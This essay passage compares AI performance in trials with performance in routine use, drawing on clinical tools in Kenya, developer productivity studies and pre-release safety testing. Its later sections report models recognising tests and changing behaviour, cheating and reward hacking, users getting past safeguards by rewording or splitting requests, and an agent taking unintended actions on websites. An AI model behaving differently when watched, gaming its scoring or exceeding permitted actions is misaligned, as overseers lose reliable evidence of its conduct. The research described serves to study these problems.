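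These health workers mostly could not recognise the model's good advice, which could have let them benefit from it despite its mistakes. About 53% of the model's recommendations would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, and 35% would have moved it further away. The health workers followed a third of the recommendations, and 58% of those brought the plan closer, only slightly more than if they had chosen at random. These figures depend on the physician's plan being correct, which it will not always have been, and on another model, GPT-5, classifying the recommendations accurately.

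### Two studies at the same clinics in Kenya

At Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, clinicians treating patients get advice from an AI tool called AI Consult but make every decision themselves. The tool runs GPT-4o in the background while a clinician fills in the patient's electronic record. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow alert that the clinician may open, or a red alert that the clinician must acknowledge.

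*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), by a team from Penda and OpenAI, reports on 39,849 visits. Penda randomly gave about half of its clinicians the tool, AI Consult. Physicians who knew nothing about the tool rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, which means they avoided one treatment error in every 14 visits. When the clinics telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference was not statistically significant, and the clinics reached fewer than 40% of the patients.

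The fall in errors came after a campaign to get clinicians to use the tool. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been chance, and clinicians often didn't correct the problems that triggered red alerts. Penda then appointed a champion at each clinic, coached individual clinicians and showed them how they ranked against their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, while it stayed at 40% in the comparison group, where the software recorded alerts but didn't show them to clinicians. The 13% reduction is therefore the effect of the tool and the campaign together. This much pressure to use a tool would move a trial towards the explanatory end of PRECIS-2.

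The rated errors were also a proxy outcome. Reviewers could judge only what clinicians had written down, and AI Consult prompted clinicians to write more complete notes. Errors in taking histories and examining patients fell the most, by 32%, but it is hard to tell from notes alone whether clinicians asked more questions or just recorded more of the answers. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

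Four days after that study ended, a pragmatic trial with funding from the Gates Foundation began at 16 Penda clinics. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes the trial as a test of effectiveness in routine care rather than efficacy under enforced use. The investigators randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, enrolled 9,691 patients, and offered no extra incentives to follow the tool's advice.

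The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). But after the investigators adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

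The direction may have changed because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI and 401 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 310 and 723. If treatment failed more often at clinics where most patients were in the AI group, the unadjusted figures would make the tool look worse than it was.

Treatment failure was so rare that even a trial of more than 9,000 patients could not estimate the tool's effect on it precisely. The investigators planned the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. The confidence interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase, so a halving is unlikely, but the tool could still have a smaller benefit or do slight harm. A second analysis estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Thirteen fewer would be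 more than half of the failures, so this analysis does not firmly exclude a large benefit. The trial provides less evidence about severe harm because it recorded only 27 hospital admissions and six deaths. Detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

By Schwartz and Lellouch's reasoning, a clinic need not reject the tool just because the difference was not statistically significant. The model cost about four cents per patient, so if it does prevent five failures per 1,000 patients, preventing each one costs about $8, excluding installation and maintenance. Spending on antibiotics also fell by about 15 cents per patient.

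Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the trial's visits rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans more highly in the AI group, where the odds of an appropriate plan were 1.71 times as high. Both Penda studies found better records without a clear benefit to patients. One reason may be that about 98% of patients avoided treatment failure even without AI, which left little room for improvement. Another may be that clinicians fully followed only 20% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts and partly followed another 57%, although the reviewers judged 92% of the alerts to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Some clinicians in the control group may also have used AI Consult in the earlier study and kept habits they learned from it, which would make the two groups more alike.

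### An alert that calls for one test

A red alert at Penda could concern any part of a visit, which makes its effect on patients hard to measure. EAGLE, a primary care trial, tested AI with a much narrower job. The software checks electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, for signs of a low ejection fraction. The ejection fraction is the share of blood the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. Doctors can treat a low one but often miss it. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021) reports that the trial randomly assigned 120 care teams at 45 clinics and hospitals to an AI group or to usual care. The software analysed every patient's electrocardiogram, but only clinicians in the AI group saw its results and its recommendations to order a heart scan.

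A trial was necessary because good validation results do not always hold for other patients. The Epic sepsis model warns hospital staff of a life-threatening reaction to infection. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.76 to 0.83 in its developer's tests but only 0.63 when University of Michigan researchers checked it on their own patients in 2021.

*Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Thao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) analysed EAGLE's results for 22,641 patients. Doctors found an ejection fraction of 40% or less in 0.9% of the AI group and 0.6% of the control group. The software flagged 6% of patients in each group. Of these, 49.6% had a scan in the AI group, compared with 38.1% in the control group, where doctors ordered scans for reasons other than the flag. In both groups, about 22% of the flagged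 patients who had a scan had the condition.

The benefit of the alerts depends heavily on how doctors respond. For every 1,000 flagged patients, usual care would lead to 381 scans and about 84 diagnoses. Showing doctors the alerts would lead to 496 scans and about 109 diagnoses. If doctors scanned all 1,000 and found the condition at the same rate, they would make about 220 diagnoses. The alerts therefore produced about 25 of a possible 136 extra diagnoses, less than a fifth, even though the software was equally accurate in both groups.

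The figure of 220 is probably too high, since doctors are likely to scan the patients who worry them most and may have good reasons not to scan others. But the proportion of scans that found the condition hardly changed when doctors ordered more scans, which suggests that many cases remained among the patients they did not scan. Getting doctors to act on more alerts might therefore add more diagnoses than making the software more accurate.

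A diagnosis is still a proxy outcome, but it is more firmly linked to patients' health than a reviewer's rating of notes. Earlier trials had shown that treating a low ejection fraction reduces hospital admissions and deaths from heart failure, and 95% of the patients with a diagnosis in EAGLE received at least one relevant drug. Thao and colleagues combined the trial's results with other research to simulate patients' lifetimes. They estimated that the software would add the equivalent of five days in full health per patient at an extra cost of $386, or about $28,000 for each healthy year gained. They assumed that the drugs work as well in patients found by the software as in the earlier trials. Among outpatients, the alerts raised the share of flagged patients who had a scan from 30.5% to 49.2%, and the estimated cost of a healthy year was $1,651.

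## Does the distinction explain gaps in software work and in safety?

A doctor in the EAGLE trial had to order a scan to find out whether an alert was right. Software developers can often check an AI model's work immediately by running the code, so they might lose less of a model's ability in routine use. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) cites two experiments in which AI sped up coding by 56% and 21%. But both experiments used artificial exercises. In one, developers built a very basic web server that had to pass tests they could see.

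Becker and colleagues at the research organisation METR ran a randomised trial much closer to routine use. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their own open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could choose any tool or none, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Earlier workplace studies had counted lines of code or submissions, which AI can increase without getting more work done. Listing the tasks before the coin flip avoided this problem.

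Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed AI had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a cut of 39%, and experts in machine learning had predicted 38%.

By PRECIS-2 criteria, this trial was pragmatic in its tasks, its setting and the freedom it gave developers. It measured the effect of being allowed to use AI, much as an intention-to-treat analysis measures the effect of being assigned a drug. But the developers were unusually expert in large, mature projects with strict standards, and the team warned against applying the result to other settings or later models. The people, tools and conditions all differed from those in the artificial exercises, so comparing the results does not isolate the gap between efficacy and effectiveness.

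### Developers who will not work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates that suggest a benefit, but METR considers the estimates unreliable.

| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
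|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same developers in the second experiment | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers in the second experiment | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR's pay cut from $150 an hour to $50 probably contributed.

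A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI makes no difference to five of them and cuts the other five to two hours each, so the average falls from ten hours to six, a saving of 40%. If the developer holds back from the study four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the average for the remaining six falls to about 8.7 hours, a saving of 13%. Random assignment can't correct this. It makes the two groups of tasks comparable, but the result applies only to tasks the developer was willing to do without AI.

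Some developers also abandoned tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of these tasks. This damages the comparison because an abandoned task has no completion time, whereas investigators can still record whether a patient who stopped taking a drug recovered. Finished tasks were also hard to time, because some developers worked on something else while waiting for an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision.

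METR (2026) believes the true saving is probably larger than its estimates, because the missing developers and tasks are those with the highest expected gains. The first trial showed that developers' expectations are a poor guide to the size of the effect. But a developer who expects to save 18 hours on a task could be badly wrong and still save more than average.

Assigning each developer to work either with or without AI on every task would stop them from choosing tasks in this way, but even more of them would refuse to join. Another solution is to give everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a program for training a model, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, both made by Anthropic. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved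 in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Some drug trials similarly compare a new drug with an existing one instead of a placebo. The pilot can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI, and because it used a single assigned task, it is closer to an efficacy trial than the study of developers' own work was.

### More code than finished software

Most coding benchmarks count a problem as solved when the code passes its tests. But project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing solutions that recent AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, according to a March 2026 METR research note. The agents might have fixed some of these with human feedback, so in that respect the test was harder than routine work.

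Something similar happens inside companies. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed about 300 million work events, such as code changes and meetings, at 718 firms up to March 2026. They compared changes at firms that had adopted AI tools with changes over the same period at firms that had not yet adopted them. After firms adopted AI agents, developers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pieces of work for review. But the number of tasks that firms completed and put into use did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase above 12%. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the code for changes.

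The study was not randomised, so its findings depend on the assumption that early and late adopters would otherwise have developed in the same way. Firms that adopt early may differ in ways that also affect their output. The team checked whether firms were completing fewer but larger tasks and found no sign of it.

Another study, by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, found the same pattern with larger numbers. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. More apps reached the popular app stores, without a matching rise in downloads or user reviews. Both studies suggest that AI can be effective at writing code but much less effective at increasing what a firm delivers, because people still have to do the steps that follow.

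The effect may be larger at firms that use AI most heavily. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that coding agents alone must have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, though Kwa's colleagues disagree. Kwa accounts for coding being only part of the job but assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. If AI writes longer code for the same purpose, the true gain is smaller.

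Faster work is also not always more valuable. METR (2026) surveyed people separately about speed, meaning how much less time a task takes, and value, meaning what they or their team would find valuable. Suppose AI cuts a ten-hour task to one hour, but the developer would never have spent ten hours on it. The developer finishes the task ten times as fast but has not gained nine hours.

Even the strongest current models do less well on real work than their benchmark scores suggest. In November 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark results (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). This does not test how much a model would help an employee, just as comparing a model with a doctor does not test how much it would help the doctor.

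### Safety tests before release

In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. They expect tests to overstate usefulness because benchmarks leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. They also warn that tests could miss dangerous abilities, since models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

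*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, identifies three limitations of the usual safety tests. The tests may cover too few of the ways people will use a model. Testers often choose or write prompts because they are likely to cause failures, so the failure rate is a poor guide to how often the model fails in ordinary use. Models also sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently. Narrow coverage and hand-picked prompts resemble the selection of patients in an efficacy trial.

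### Who benefits from ideal conditions?

Ideal conditions make a treatment look better in a drug trial than it will be in practice, but in safety testing they can make a system look either more or less dangerous, depending on what the testers measure.

A developer may want to know whether a model could help a novice with dangerous laboratory work. Conditions are ideal for the user when the model has no safeguards and the user has training, equipment and plenty of time. A test under these conditions estimates the worst case for everyone else. If the model doesn't help even then, it probably won't help people in worse conditions. The test may greatly overstate the typical risk, but someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know the worst case.

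Randomised trials can compare novices doing laboratory biology with and without AI. Luca Righetti helped run a trial of AI in biology and drew lessons from it for safety testing in a February 2026 note for METR. Becker and colleagues noted that, by mid-2025, studies of whether AI helps people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats had produced mixed results. If novices in a laboratory trial do no better with AI, they may have used it badly, as many participants did in Bean and colleagues' experiment, and determined people could learn to use it better. A finding of no benefit also applies only to the tasks, the time allowed and the model in the trial.

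Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues add that it is hard to judge how much the difficulty of obtaining materials still limits novices. A test of what a model can explain does not measure that obstacle, so it may overstate the danger.

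For a safeguard, favourable conditions are misleading in the dangerous direction. Imagine a filter that blocks 99% of harmful requests when people ask plainly and only once. A user who rewords the request 50 times, with an independent 1% chance of success each time, has about a 40% chance of getting through:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.40

Real attempts to get past safeguards are not independent, and some rewordings work much better than others. Bengio and colleagues report that users can still sometimes succeed by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. Testers should therefore test safeguards under the hardest conditions, including against skilled and persistent attackers.

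In both cases, cautious testers give the advantage to the person who might cause harm. Even such a test doesn't guarantee a true worst case, because the testers may miss the best way to use a model or attack it.

### When a model recognises a test

Unlike a pill, an AI model can behave differently because it is being tested, as patients and doctors can in a trial. There is growing evidence that current models do this. METR researchers Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents examine 19 tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and 36 tests of ability. In November 2026 they reported that recent models were increasingly able to distinguish alignment tests from ability tests, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap.

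Anthropic looks for this recognition inside its models as well as in what they write. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity suggested that it had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the recognition changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, so readers cannot tell whether the audit made the model look safer or less safe than it is.

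*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment on a task that tempted models to cheat. In some runs, an added sentence told the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The effect sizes are uncertain because the work took only a couple of days and the comparison used a single environment.

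Safety tests can make models look worse than they are in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) describes a study at OpenAI of how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models made the right decision less often in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling the models only that they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them what the test was for changed their success rates substantially, and a correct description had the opposite effect to an incorrect one.

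These results are more compatible than they seem, because the sentence in peralice's experiment revealed the test's purpose as well as its existence. A model might continue past a warning if it interprets the test as a measure of task completion, but stop if it interprets the test as a measure of its conduct. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) confirms that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Because the direction of this influence varies, no standard correction will turn a test result into a prediction of behaviour in use.

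Williams and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by building a test from real conversations. They took past ChatGPT conversations from users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data, removed identifying information, and had the new model write the next reply. In these simulations, models suspected they were being tested about as rarely as in real use, and much less often than in traditional tests. For types of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, the simulations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for tests built from difficult prompts.

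The simulations were worse at predicting how often some failures would occur. "Calculator hacking" is a form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits the way its work is scored. The team predicted it in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The main cause seems to have been differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which better engineering could reduce. Overall, the forecasts for the 20 types of misbehaviour were no more accurate than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

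### Rare failures among very many uses

A doctor gives a drug to one patient at a time, but the same AI model can answer millions of people on the day it is released. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems each week in early 2026. A failure too rare to appear in testing can therefore happen many times in use.

Suppose testers run a model 1,000 times and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.003. So at 95% confidence, the test rules out only rates above about 3 in 1,000. A rate of 3 in 1,000 would mean 3,000 failures in a million uses. To rule out rates above one in a million, the testers would need about three million runs without a failure. These figures apply to real use only if the test runs resemble it.

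A small test can easily miss a rare failure. Calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 occurred at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 replies. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 replies would have about a 70% chance of containing no cases, but a million replies would contain about 352.

The same arithmetic applies to drug trials. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular reaction, the reaction could still affect about one patient in 1,000. Regulators therefore continue to collect reports of harm after they approve a drug. AI developers can also watch for problems after release. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring models during training and deployment, alongside running fixed tests and deliberately trying to make models misbehave.

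*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses self-driving cars to explain why counting incidents isn't enough to measure risk. A company whose cars drive further will have more crashes to report even if each mile is just as safe. Researchers need the distance driven and a comparison with human drivers on similar roads in similar conditions. Severe crashes are so rare that showing a difference can take hundreds of millions of miles.

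A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can count its uses and examine a random sample of them, whereas a drug company may never hear about a harm that no doctor reports. But outsiders usually depend on the AI company for the numbers of uses and failures. The company can also change or withdraw the model for everyone at once, which it cannot do if anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. Bengio and colleagues note that people can run these downloadable models where nobody monitors them.

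Observation can reveal problems before customers are involved. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Claude could not have taken those actions in a test without internet access. But the report does not show how often customers encounter similar behaviour, since their tasks, permissions and safeguards may differ from those inside the company.
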